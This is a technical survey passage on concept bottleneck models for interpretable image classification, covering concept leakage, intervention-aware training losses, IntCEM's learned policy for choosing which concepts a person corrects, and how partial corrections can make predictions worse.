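The proof does not show that training with L_int produces localisation, and optimising for localisation directly is usually intractable. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it arises from simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler functions when several fit the data equally well. L_int always supplies the true value of "black wing" in the same place, so the simple solution is to read it there and use the rest of the representation for what the concepts leave out. An encoder that also stored wing colour in its residual units would have to learn the same concept twice.

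The most striking evidence comes from a network trained with no concept loss at all. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned each of the 22 concepts of incomplete CUB to a neuron in the network's penultimate layer, and L_int overwrote those neurons with the true values during training. Nothing else linked the neurons to the concepts. After training, overwriting them improved the network's accuracy, and their own outputs had come to track the concepts, with a mean AUC of 80.79%. (The AUC is the chance that a photograph with the concept gets a higher output than one without it, so guessing gives 50%.)

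This is good evidence that L_int alone can align neurons with concepts. It is weaker evidence for simplicity bias, because the alignment has a more direct explanation: both passes use the same label-predictor weights. L_int fits those weights to true concept values, and the ordinary label loss then pushes the neurons towards outputs that work with those weights. The neurons would come to resemble the concepts whether or not networks prefer simple solutions.

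### Results on incomplete CUB and other data

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 image network, a linear label predictor and the 22-concept version of CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga added L_int to six kinds of model: joint CBMs on probabilities and on logits, CEMs without RandInt, Hybrid CBMs with 500 residual units, and post-hoc CBMs (fitted on top of an already trained network) with and without a residual channel. All six became more receptive to corrections, often with no loss of label or concept accuracy.

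The Hybrid CBM received the closest examination, because its 500 residual units give it so much room to leak. This is how it compares with an independent CBM, which leaks very little:

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM, λ_int = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected accuracy (%) | 47.61 | 73.31 |
| Mean concept AUC (%) | 93.90 | 93.65 |
| Top five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The last row compares how the two models use concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model's label predictor and counted how many the two lists had in common. The Hybrid CBM shared 4.31 of the five on average, although its five came from 522 units. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a Hybrid CBM trained without L_int shared only 2.01. The pattern also held for shorter and longer lists.

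So the loss makes the label predictor give the concepts weights like those in an independent CBM. Comparing weights is less informative about how much the model relies on everything else, because five hundred small weights can add up to a large effect. A residual unit with a small weight but large outputs can also matter more than a concept unit whose output never exceeds 1. The 26-point lead in uncorrected accuracy presumably comes from the residual units.

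The concept AUC also misses some errors, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. A later test by Verghese and colleagues used squared error instead. They trained Hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts, with and without L_int. Mean label accuracy was slightly higher with L_int (78.21% compared with 77.94%), but the squared error of the concept estimates rose from 0.1410 to 0.1558. The larger error would matter to someone who uses the estimates to decide what to correct.

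In the same test, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average label loss by 0.0198 for the model trained without L_int and reduced it by 0.0019 for the model trained with it. Training with L_int removed the harm, but correcting every concept still helped very little.

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiments on four other tasks: CUB with all 312 noisy attributes, SUN, CIFAR-10 with 143 machine-generated concepts, and the Animals with Attributes dataset (AwA2) with only 9 of its 85 attributes. CEMs and Hybrid CBMs also became highly receptive to corrections on these tasks.

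The main failure also appeared on the nine-attribute task, where joint CBMs on probabilities, trained with L_int, started out more accurate than independent CBMs but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. These models store extra information in the concept values themselves, like the 0.6 and 0.9 of the two bird species, so corrections erase it. If accuracy falls during correction in a scalar model with few concepts, this is a sign that the model needs a residual channel or concept vectors, which a larger λ_int does not provide. If accuracy stays flat in a model with a large residual channel, λ_int may be too low or the channel may have memorised the training data. Comparing L_int on training and validation images helps distinguish these two causes.

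### The case for removing leakage

Critics of leakage mainly worry that a correction may overwrite useful information along with the wrong value, that a person who reads the concepts cannot reconstruct how the model reached its label, and that hidden information may include accidental patterns that fail on new kinds of data.

The results above answer the first worry for models whose extra information survives a correction. On the second, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept set cannot fully explain predictions in any model, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The first half of this reply goes too far, because a CBM without leakage computes its label from the concepts alone. The concepts therefore account for the model's prediction, even when it is wrong, but they cannot account for the true label. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the third worry as legitimate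 but regards it as a general problem of neural networks.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) defined separate scores for leakage about the label and leakage between concepts. CEMs carry label information by design, but they also found leakage between concepts, which is harder to defend. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) draws the same distinction, accepting that well-controlled leakage about the label can help when concepts are incomplete but treating leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

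### Minimal concept bottleneck models

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make the most direct attempt to remove leakage. They argue that the ordinary concept loss requires a representation to contain its concept but does not stop it from containing anything else. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that concept j's representation Zⱼ holds about the image X once the concept's true value Cⱼ is known.

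In practice, the penalty is simple. For a yes-or-no concept, it is proportional to

(zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the encoder's output and the target tⱼ is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A weight γ sets its strength. Training also adds random noise to each output, which blurs small differences between images.

A correction then sets zⱼ to +3 or −3, which are also the encoder's training targets. This addresses both failures in the earlier examples without simulating any corrections. The penalty pulls the outputs for the two black-winged species towards the same value, so a correction erases little hidden difference between them. It also pulls an underconfident encoder's outputs towards the values a person would supply, which keeps corrected and uncorrected concepts on the same scale.

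To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes that help to determine the label. They then estimated what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the representation removed, beyond what the true concepts already did. MPI3D and Shapes3D are synthetic images of simple objects; the other three sets are photographs. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary CBM | Accuracy, weak penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
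|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB, 12 concept groups | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2, 20 concepts | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

These accuracies are for uncorrected models. The collapse on the synthetic tasks is expected from the sufficiency proof. On MPI3D, for example, the label is the object's shape, which depends partly on a withheld attribute, its horizontal position. A representation that holds only the listed concepts cannot determine the shape. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy should not count against the model, since it reflects less reliance on hidden information. This is a fair reading, but users still get more wrong labels. Concept accuracy fell only slightly; on CUB, it went from 96.3% to 95.8% under the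 strong penalty.

When concepts were corrected, minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty did best on CIFAR-10 and CUB, ahead of ordinary CBMs and two other families of models that predict the label from rounded or sampled concept values. Ordinary CBMs sometimes got worse after many corrections. On AwA2, where little information had leaked to begin with, the models performed almost identically.

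It is less clear that removing leakage caused the improvement. The weak penalty reduced measured leakage only from 3.8% to 3.4% on CUB, which is well within the variation between runs, and from 18.5% to 18.0% on CIFAR-10, yet it was among the best-performing settings when concepts were corrected. Much of the improvement may have come from putting predicted and corrected values on the same scale.

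A builder cannot measure leakage of attributes that nobody has labelled, so Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing γ using substitute measures that need only the listed concepts. One is the Oracle Impurity Score, which measures how much extra information each concept's representation carries about the other concepts. This score rose and fell with their leakage measure on all five tasks, though less reliably on AwA2.

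### A bottleneck penalty for existing models

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the total information that the concept layer holds about the image, while the usual losses preserve the information needed to predict the concepts and the label. They designed the penalty to be added to existing models, and tested two versions of it on plain CBMs, probabilistic CBMs, IntCEM and others.

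The version that estimates this information directly raised the uncorrected accuracy of joint CBMs from 70.8% to 72.6% on CUB and from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, a set of object photographs. On AwA2, it changed no model's accuracy by more than half a point. Impurity scores also fell, from 4.69 to 2.00 for joint CBMs on CUB. So a penalty on excess information does not have to reduce accuracy, at least at the strength tested.

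As concepts were corrected, the accuracy of joint CBMs trained without the penalty dipped partway through, while that of the penalised models rose steadily. The penalty raised average accuracy over the correction curve from 84.8% to 92.2% on AwA2 and from 54.4% to 64.6% on CUB. The CUB averages need some caution because a curve that starts at 72.6% and only rises cannot average 64.6%, so the two sets of CUB figures cannot describe the same trained models. The advantage also depended on decent concept labels. After Galliamov and colleagues replaced 64 of the CUB concepts with noise, the model without the penalty was slightly more accurate, at 32.1% compared with 29.3%.

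Galliamov and colleagues also found that, in some cases, ordinary CBMs held less information about the image than penalised ones, so the penalised models did not improve simply by holding less. They suggest that ordinary CBMs discard useful information indiscriminately, and that the penalty leads to a better selection of what to keep.

### Does IntCEM work because it leaks?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) suspected that training IntCEM, a concept embedding model (CEM), on sequences of corrections would encourage leakage, because the vectors in a CEM can still carry extra information after a correction. To test this, they compared impurity scores, in per cent, on five tasks. In two of these, the model predicts whether the sum of 12 handwritten digits reaches half of its maximum.

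| Task | CEM | IntCEM |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, all 12 digits as concepts | 28.25 | 30.97 |
| Digit sums, 8 of 12 digits as concepts | 34.09 | 36.73 |
| CUB | 42.54 | 45.86 |
| Incomplete CUB | 42.13 | 38.79 |
| CelebA | 40.63 | 50.87 |

IntCEM leaked more on four of the five and was also more receptive to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that leakage might be a healthy by-product of richer concept representations, but called the study preliminary.

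On incomplete CUB, the exception, IntCEM had the lower impurity score, yet it reached 96.52% with every concept corrected, compared with 91.47% for the CEM. Galliamov and colleagues' penalty also reduced IntCEM's impurity score on CUB, from 8.74 to 6.07, while improving its response to corrections. (The two papers' scores are on very different levels, so they can only be compared within each paper.) Greater leakage between concepts therefore doesn't explain IntCEM's receptiveness to corrections, or at least not all of it.

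None of this contradicts the argument for L_int. The impurity score measures leakage between concepts, while sufficiency concerns information about the label, so a model can lose that leakage and still keep the label information. The experiments do not show which approach works better on an incomplete concept set, since Espinosa Zarlenga's comparisons include neither bottleneck method. The two approaches may also be compatible. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra unlabelled unit to hold the label information that their penalty removes from the concepts. That would be a Hybrid CBM with clean concept units, which is close to a model with both sufficiency and localisation.

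## Learning which concept to ask about while training on corrections

A person who corrects a model usually has time for only a few concepts, so it matters which ones they correct first. RandInt gives every concept the same chance of replacement, and the full-correction loss replaces them all, so neither prepares a model for corrections to a few well-chosen concepts. IntCEM, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to do this by adding a policy network to a CEM to choose which concept to correct next. The policy trains alongside the rest of the model, which trains on the corrections the policy chooses.

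This may help the policy choose better questions once the model is in use, and it may also help the model respond better to corrections of any kind. The published experiments make it possible to roughly separate these two effects, and on most tasks the learned policy contributes less than the 2023 paper suggests.

### One training step

Each step of IntCEM training goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes the concept vectors and the probabilities pᵢ from the image.
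2. A random draw replaces some concepts with their true values. Each concept group has a 25% chance, as in the group version of RandInt.
3. A second random draw sets the number of further corrections, T, to any whole number from 1 up to a maximum. All are equally likely.
4. The policy reads the mixed vectors and the mask of corrections made so far, and outputs a probability for each concept group. The code samples one group from these probabilities and inserts its true values. It repeats this T times, each time from the updated vectors and mask.
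5. The label predictor runs on the vectors from the start of the sequence and on those from the end, which gives two label losses.
6. Backpropagation computes the gradients of the total loss, and the optimiser updates the encoder, the label predictor and the policy together.

On CUB, a sequence starts with about 7 of the 28 groups corrected, then corrects up to six more. CelebA has only six concepts. With T drawn from 1 to 6, about 42% of its sequences end with every concept corrected, assuming the policy never picks the same concept twice. RandInt corrects every concept in 0.02% of draws.

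### The three losses

The total loss is

label loss + λ × concept loss + λ_roll × rollout loss

The concept loss is the usual one and depends only on the encoder's original estimates. The label loss combines the losses at the two ends of the sequence:

label loss = (start loss + γᵀ × end loss) / (1 + γᵀ)

The builder chooses γ, normally greater than 1, so that an error after a long sequence is weighted more heavily than one after a short sequence. With γ = 1.1 and T = 6, γᵀ is 1.77, so the end of the sequence gets 1.77 / 2.77, or about 64%, of the weight in the label loss, and the start gets about 36%. Dividing by 1 + γᵀ makes the two weights add up to 1, so a long sequence does not count for more in total than a short one.

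The rollout loss trains the policy to copy a rule called Skyline, which always picks the concept whose correction would most increase the probability of the true label. If sₜ is Skyline's choice at step t, and ψₜ(sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to that choice, then

rollout loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log ψₜ(sₜ)

For example, suppose T is 2 and the label predictor initially gives the true species a probability of 0.30. Correcting the wing colour would raise this to 0.60 and correcting the beak shape would raise it to 0.45, so Skyline picks the wing. The policy gives the wing a probability of 0.5, but the random draw selects the beak. After the beak is corrected, Skyline picks the wing again. The policy now gives the wing a probability of 0.8, the draw selects it, and the true species ends with a probability of 0.80.

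The rollout loss is the average of −log 0.5 and −log 0.8, or 0.46. The start and end losses are 1.20 and 0.22, and γ² is 1.21, so the label loss is (1.20 + 1.21 × 0.22) / 2.21, or 0.67. The right answers for the rollout loss came from Skyline, but the model trained on states reached through the policy's own sampled choices.

### Why Skyline is available only in training

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) first proposed Skyline in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*. To choose a concept, the code inserts the true value of each remaining concept in turn, runs the label predictor, and records the probability of the true label. This requires the true label and the true values of concepts that nobody has been asked about yet. Training data contain both, but neither is available in use, because the model has to predict the label and the person has not yet supplied the concept values.

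The policy must therefore guess Skyline's choice from the encoder's vectors, and cannot be expected to match Skyline. Skyline can even do better than correcting every concept, because it can leave a wrong estimate in place when the error favours the right label. On the task with 12 handwritten digits, IntCEM's AUC was 99.93% after Skyline corrected a quarter of the digits, but 99.51% after all of them were corrected.

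Skyline is also greedy. It evaluates only the next correction, so it can rate two concepts as useless when they help only if both are corrected.

### How gradients reach the policy

The label loss at the end of a sequence depends on which concepts the policy picked, so it could also train the policy. But each pick is discrete, and a tiny change in the policy's probabilities usually doesn't change it, so backpropagation can't provide a useful gradient for the policy.

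Gumbel-Softmax sampling gets around this. For each concept group, the code draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes the noise −log(−log u). It adds this noise to the logarithm of the policy's probability and picks the group with the largest sum. With this kind of noise, each group wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. Applying a softmax to the same sums gives a soft version of the pick, which changes smoothly with the policy's output. The first pick in the example above could have come about like this:

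| Concept group | Policy's probability | Logarithm | Noise | Sum | Soft value | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing colour | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Beak shape | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Tail pattern | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.30 | −1.91 | 0.09 | 0 |

The label predictor receives the hard pick from the last column, as it would in use. At this step, backpropagation uses the slope of the soft values instead. This approximation, called a straight-through estimator, gives the policy a usable gradient.

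The correction formula shows what that gradient rewards. The mixing weight is qᵢ = μᵢ cᵢ + (1 − μᵢ) pᵢ, so its slope with respect to the mask is cᵢ − pᵢ. If g is the gradient of the end loss with respect to the mixed vector of concept i, then the gradient for picking that concept is

(cᵢ − pᵢ) × g · (vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻)

The first factor is the encoder's error. If the estimate is already right, this factor is close to zero, and the label loss does not train the policy to pick the concept. The rest measures how much the label loss would change if the mixture moved from one concept vector to the other. A concept therefore scores well if the encoder estimates it wrongly and the label depends on it.

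During training, the sampler sometimes picks a group that already has its true values. The code caps the mask at 1, so the repeated pick changes nothing and the sequence has one fewer correction than intended. In use, the model picks the most probable of the groups that nobody has corrected yet.

### Choosing the settings

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied each setting on CUB while holding the others fixed:

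| Setting | Value used on CUB | Result of varying it | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an initial correction | 0.25 | Slower gains from corrections at 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Maximum length | 2, rising to 6 | Slower gains at 1 | 5 to 10 |
| γ | 1.1 | Little change between 0.5 and 2 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| λ_roll | 1 | Lower uncorrected accuracy at high values | 0.1 to 5 |
| λ | 5 | Lower concept accuracy at very small values | Tune on validation data |

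The maximum length grows by a factor of 1.005 at every training step, so it goes from 2 to 6 in about 220 steps, or 12 passes through the CUB training images. This is meant to let the encoder learn reasonable concepts before much of the training goes toward the policy.

When the maximum length is 1, the model never trains on a chain of corrections chosen by the policy. An initial probability of 0.75 leaves the policy few useful concepts to pick, because 21 of the 28 groups are corrected before its first choice. With an initial probability of 0, every sequence starts from the uncorrected model, which almost never happens on CUB at the usual setting. A builder who cares most about uncorrected accuracy could reasonably try 0.

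The result for γ is more surprising than it looks. The tested values cover very different objectives, as the end of the sequence's share of the label loss shows:

| Length of sequence | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 11% | 57% | 77% | 89% |
| 6 | 2% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

Higher values of γ made the model slightly less accurate without corrections and slightly more accurate after a few. Even a γ of 0.5, which penalises late errors less than early ones, did no visible damage, which suggests that RandInt's equal penalties are not a serious weakness.

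The weight of the rollout loss, λ_roll, needs more care because its effect depends on the task. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 reduced uncorrected accuracy on CUB from 77.79% to 76.20%, and mean concept AUC from 93.39% to 89.63%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that a high weight lets the model rely on corrections and make more mistakes without them. On CelebA, the same change raised uncorrected accuracy from 30.66% to 38.09% and mean concept AUC from 85.35% to 88.25%. The researchers compared weights of 0.1, 1 and 5 by the area under the validation intervention curve, and chose 5 for CelebA and 1 for the other tasks.

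With λ_roll set to zero, IntCEM's policy learned only from the label loss, yet IntCEM still overtook an ordinary CEM on CUB within five corrections. Copying Skyline is therefore not essential on CUB.

### The rules it competes with

The main rival to a learned policy is CooP, a hand-designed rule from Chauhan and colleagues. It works on any trained CBM and gives each remaining concept a score:

α × uncertainty + β × importance − cost weight × cost

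Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept estimate. Importance is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted label once the concept's value is known. CooP asks about the concept with the highest score, inserts the answer and recomputes the scores. On birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, CooP was 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than competing methods after five questions.

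The importance formula, as Chauhan and colleagues write it, averages over the possible answers before taking the absolute value, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose the current label has a probability of 0.6 and the concept is equally likely to be present or absent. If "present" would raise the label's probability to 0.9 and "absent" would lower it to 0.3, the average is still 0.6 and the importance is zero, although either answer would change the probability by 0.3. Averaging the sizes of the changes would avoid this.

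Unlike CooP, IntCEM has no cost term, so its policy assigns the same cost to every question. In the chest x-ray data, almost anyone can spot a support device, but some findings need a radiologist. A policy that doesn't account for this difference could use the radiologist's time on questions of little value.

The uncertainty rule that Shin and colleagues tested on CUB is simpler. It picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5 and needs no training or tuning.

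### What the learned policy adds

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran three comparisons that help to isolate the policy. They trained one version of IntCEM on random sequences, with no policy at all. They took the full IntCEM and corrected its concepts in different orders. And they trained a separate policy to copy Skyline after IntCEM itself had finished training, which is known as behavioural cloning. The table gives label accuracy in per cent after corrections to a quarter and a half of the concept groups, averaged over five runs:

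| Model | Order of corrections | CUB, 25% | CUB, 50% | Incomplete CUB, 25% | Incomplete CUB, 50% | CelebA, 25% | CelebA, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM with RandInt | Random | 84.08 | 89.66 | 77.83 | 82.32 | 33.27 | 38.82 |
| CEM with RandInt | CooP | 89.09 | 93.60 | 80.77 | 87.17 | 38.83 | 46.48 |
| IntCEM trained on random sequences | Random | 88.46 | 95.89 | 78.15 | 85.31 | 33.45 | 40.71 |
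| IntCEM | Random | 88.53 | 96.14 | 78.34 | 85.86 | 42.25 | 52.01 |
| IntCEM | Cloned policy | 88.43 | 96.28 | 79.06 | 86.74 | 48.47 | 59.95 |
| IntCEM | Jointly trained policy | 94.10 | 99.17 | 81.71 | 90.69 | 47.63 | 62.01 |
| IntCEM | Least certain first | 93.37 | 98.52 | 82.20 | 91.21 | 50.82 | 65.47 |
| IntCEM | CooP | 94.68 | 99.27 | 82.34 | 91.25 | 50.72 | 65.47 |
| IntCEM | Skyline | 99.76 | 99.92 | 90.16 | 96.38 | 62.48 | 70.84 |

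The jointly trained policy is much better than a random order on all three tasks. But CooP is slightly better than the learned policy in every column, and the uncertainty rule also beats it on incomplete CUB and CelebA. So someone who has already trained an IntCEM has little reason to use its policy for choosing questions on these tasks.

The learned policy compares more favourably with other methods on the digit tasks. After corrections to a quarter of the 12 digits, it reached an AUC of 94.75%, against 93.16% for CooP and 93.78% for a random order. A fixed order that started with the digits whose correction had helped most on validation data did slightly better, at 95.14%. This is probably because some positions hold digits up to 9 and others only up to 2, so the same positions tend to matter most in every example.

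Joint training usually gave a better policy than cloning Skyline afterwards. On CUB, the cloned policy was no better than a random order after a quarter of the corrections. This is weaker evidence for joint training than it seems, because the cloned policy learned from only 5,000 examples of Skyline's choices, while the joint policy saw more than three million on CUB at the average training length. The cloning examples also started with half of the concepts already corrected on average, so they contained few early choices. That fits the results on CUB, where the cloned policy did poorly at first but had nearly caught up by three quarters of the corrections, at 99.67% compared with 99.82% for the joint policy.

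### How much comes from the policy

The rows of the table can be subtracted to divide IntCEM's lead over the CEM into parts. With half of the concept groups corrected, the gains in percentage points are:

| Change | CUB | Incomplete CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From RandInt to IntCEM's random sequences in training | 6.23 | 2.99 | 1.89 |
| From random sequences to the learned policy in training | 0.25 | 0.55 | 11.30 |
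| From a random order to the learned policy in use | 3.03 | 4.83 | 10.00 |

Using the policy during training made almost no difference to how the model responded to random corrections on the two bird tasks, or on the two digit tasks, where the versions trained with and without it were within about 0.1 points of each other. Most of the improvement in receptiveness on CUB came from the longer sequences and the second label loss, neither of which needs a policy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that a learned policy in training gives a significant boost, but almost all their evidence that it affects the model itself comes from CelebA.

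The effect is large there, and a better order of questions cannot explain it. Order no longer matters once all six concepts are corrected, yet the full IntCEM still reached 70.02%, compared with 53.39% for the version trained on random sequences.

The cause is less clear. Removing the policy also removes the rollout loss, whose gradients pass through the policy into the concept vectors. On CelebA, a heavier rollout loss greatly improved accuracy even without corrections, so the loss may have improved the vectors directly. To predict Skyline's choice, the policy needs information about where the estimates are likely to be wrong, and the encoder can lower the loss by putting that information into the vectors. The paper does not include an experiment that trains with the rollout loss but chooses corrections at random, which would show whether the loss or the choice of corrections was responsible.

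These figures don't measure the benefit of training on some corrections rather than none, because the baseline CEM already trains with RandInt. Espinosa Zarlenga's results for CEMs without RandInt suggest that training on corrections is essential, at least on incomplete CUB. Once a model has been trained this way, the choice of questions also matters a good deal, and changing it does not require retraining. Switching an ordinary CEM from random questions to CooP gained 5.0 points on CUB after a quarter of the corrections, slightly more than the 4.4 gained by training on IntCEM's random sequences.

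However, better questions cannot make up for a model that responds less to corrections. On CUB, a CEM reached 96.96% when Skyline chose three quarters of its corrections, while IntCEM reached 98.98% with the same number chosen at random.

For a new dataset, it helps to compare the trained IntCEM's validation curves under a random order, the uncertainty rule and the learned policy. If the learned policy is no better than a random order, it has failed to learn, and the rollout weight and the maximum length are the first things to check. If it only matches the uncertainty rule, the simpler rule is enough for choosing questions. The policy may still have improved the model during training, as it did on CelebA, but checking this requires a second model trained on random sequences.

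### The time needed to choose a question

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also timed each policy on trained IntCEMs. Their column headings give milliseconds, though the caption says microseconds:

| Task | Random | Learned policy | Least certain first | CooP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, all 12 digits as concepts | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Digit sums, 8 of 12 digits as concepts | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
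| CUB | 2.91 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 4.77 |
| Incomplete CUB | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CooP is slower when there are many concepts, because it tries the possible answers for each one. On incomplete CUB, it took 1.7 times as long as the learned policy. The learned policy took about as long as choosing concepts at random, so nearly all of its time is overhead that every policy shares.

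Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that IntCEM can eventually make up for its longer training by choosing questions faster. On CUB, IntCEM took about two hours longer to train than a CEM, while tuning CooP took up to 45 minutes. The learned policy saves 1.87 milliseconds per question, so it would need about 2.5 million questions to make up the difference. A person takes seconds to answer each question, which makes a saving of milliseconds negligible, so the choice between these policies should depend on accuracy.

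### Later policies

IntCEM assumes that the person's answers are right, and a few wrong ones can sharply reduce its accuracy. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop that assumption. Their model learns to hand a concept to a person only when the person is more likely to get it right. Besides "present" and "absent", each concept predictor has a third possible output, "defer". If q stands for the predicted probabilities of these three outputs, the basic loss for a concept is

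−log q(true value) − log q(defer), where the second term applies only if the person's answer is right

Suppose that for a certain kind of image the concept is present with probability p and the person is right with probability h. The average loss is lowest when the model's outputs for present, absent and defer are in the proportion p : (1 − p) : h. The model therefore learns to defer when h is larger than both p and 1 − p. If the person is right 80% of the time, the model predicts a concept with p = 0.9 itself and defers to the person on one with p = 0.7.

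Without a penalty for deferring, the system would pass every concept that is at all uncertain to a person who is always right, so the full loss includes one. The label predictor can also defer, and when the penalty was below 0.05 on a synthetic task, the system passed every final label to the person.

This policy trains together with the concept predictors, but in the main experiments the label predictor trains separately. Pugnana and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the right deferral rule only if the label loss does not affect the concept predictors and the predictors share no trainable weights. As a result, the decision to defer does not depend on the label. The model can still defer to a person on a concept that is hard to judge but irrelevant to the species, whereas Skyline would skip it. The model also makes all its deferrals at once, so a person's answer about one concept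 cannot affect which concept they are asked about next.

Joint training by reinforcement learning is older than IntCEM and comes from a more general problem, in which a classifier can acquire extra input features at a cost. Chauhan and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Shim, Hwang and Yang that trains the classifier together with an agent that decides which feature to acquire and when to stop. They used this method as a baseline, and CooP did better on concept questions. They attribute CooP's advantage to the CBM, which can estimate every concept from the image before asking anything.

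Other recent methods choose the questions separately from training the model. Shen (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, converts the label predictor of a trained CBM into a small tree-based model and uses it to find the concepts most worth correcting. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts the concepts in a fixed order and trains a separate label predictor for each number of corrections. With 16 concepts corrected, the label predictor trained for 16 reached 88.71%, while the one trained for all 112 reached 83.03%. With 32 corrected, the corresponding figures were 98.46% and 91.92%. The paper attributes the gap to the mixture of corrected and estimated values that the full predictor receives. Separate predictors avoid this mixture, but the questions come in the same order for every image.

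Verghese and colleagues also train on sequences of corrections but choose them at random, partly to avoid the extra computation of training a policy. They acknowledge that this creates a mismatch between training and use if people later follow a policy, and they leave training under different policies to future work. IntCEM's results suggest that the mismatch would do little harm on the bird tasks, but this is less certain for a task like CelebA.

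## Keeping partial corrections from making predictions worse

People who can correct a model usually make only a few corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two user studies in which 705 participants identified fraudulent emails or distinguished two species of sparrow. Some participants could correct a CBM's six concepts while they judged ten items. They changed an average of 6.87 of the 60 concept values in the email study and 9.62 in the bird study, fewer than one per item. About a third of these participants never changed any.

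A model in use therefore usually has some concepts corrected and the rest left as the encoder estimated them. Neither the ordinary label loss nor the full-correction loss covers this case. Verghese and colleagues studied how often partial corrections make label predictions worse, and proposed a loss that penalises this.

### Harm after some corrections and after all of them

Let S be the set of concepts that a person corrects. R(S) is the average label loss once those concepts have their true values, with all other concepts and any residual units unchanged, and R(∅) is the average loss with no corrections. The intervention harm of S is

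η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

Correcting the concepts in S is harmful if η(S) is above zero and safe otherwise. If S contains every concept, η(S) is the full harm, which Verghese and colleagues also call endpoint harm. For any smaller set, η(S) is the partial harm. A model with 50 concepts has one full correction and about 10¹⁵ partial ones.

The definition uses loss, so a correction can be harmful without changing any answer. If the probability of the right species falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the loss rises by 0.13, even if the model still predicts that species. The definition also averages over images, which can hide damage to some of them. Suppose correcting "black wing" on 100 photographs lowers the loss by 1.0 on ten, raises it by 0.5 on fifteen, and doesn't change it on the rest. The average loss falls by 0.025, so the correction counts as safe even though it raised the loss on more photographs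 than it lowered it on.

### Errors that cancel

Partial harm can occur even when the label predictor is perfect. Let the label be the difference between two concepts, c₁ − c₂. Both concepts are present in an image, but the encoder predicts that both are absent:

| Concepts corrected | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Concept 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
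| Concept 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Wrong |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |

The two errors cancel until someone corrects one of them. This example has no leakage, and the encoder's outputs are on the same scale as a person's answers.

Whether this causes harm on average depends on how often the errors coincide. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the two concepts, each equal to the true value minus the estimate. With squared loss, the average loss is the mean of (e₁ − e₂)² before any correction and the mean of e₂² after a correction to concept 1. The harm is therefore

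η({1}) = 2 × mean of e₁e₂ − mean of e₁²

If the errors in the two concepts are never in opposite directions, correcting concept 1 is harmful when more than half of its errors coincide with an error in concept 2. Shared causes, such as a shadow over the whole bird, can easily make errors coincide this often.

Labels that depend on a difference are common in medicine. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) presents a CBM that compares two MRI scans of a brain tumour and classifies its response to treatment. Under the clinical criteria used in the paper, growth of at least 40% in volume counts as progression. Suppose a tumour measures 10 cm³ on both scans, but the model estimates 5 cm³ for each. The estimated change of 0% is correct. If a radiologist corrects only the later volume, the tumour appears to have doubled, which would count as progression.

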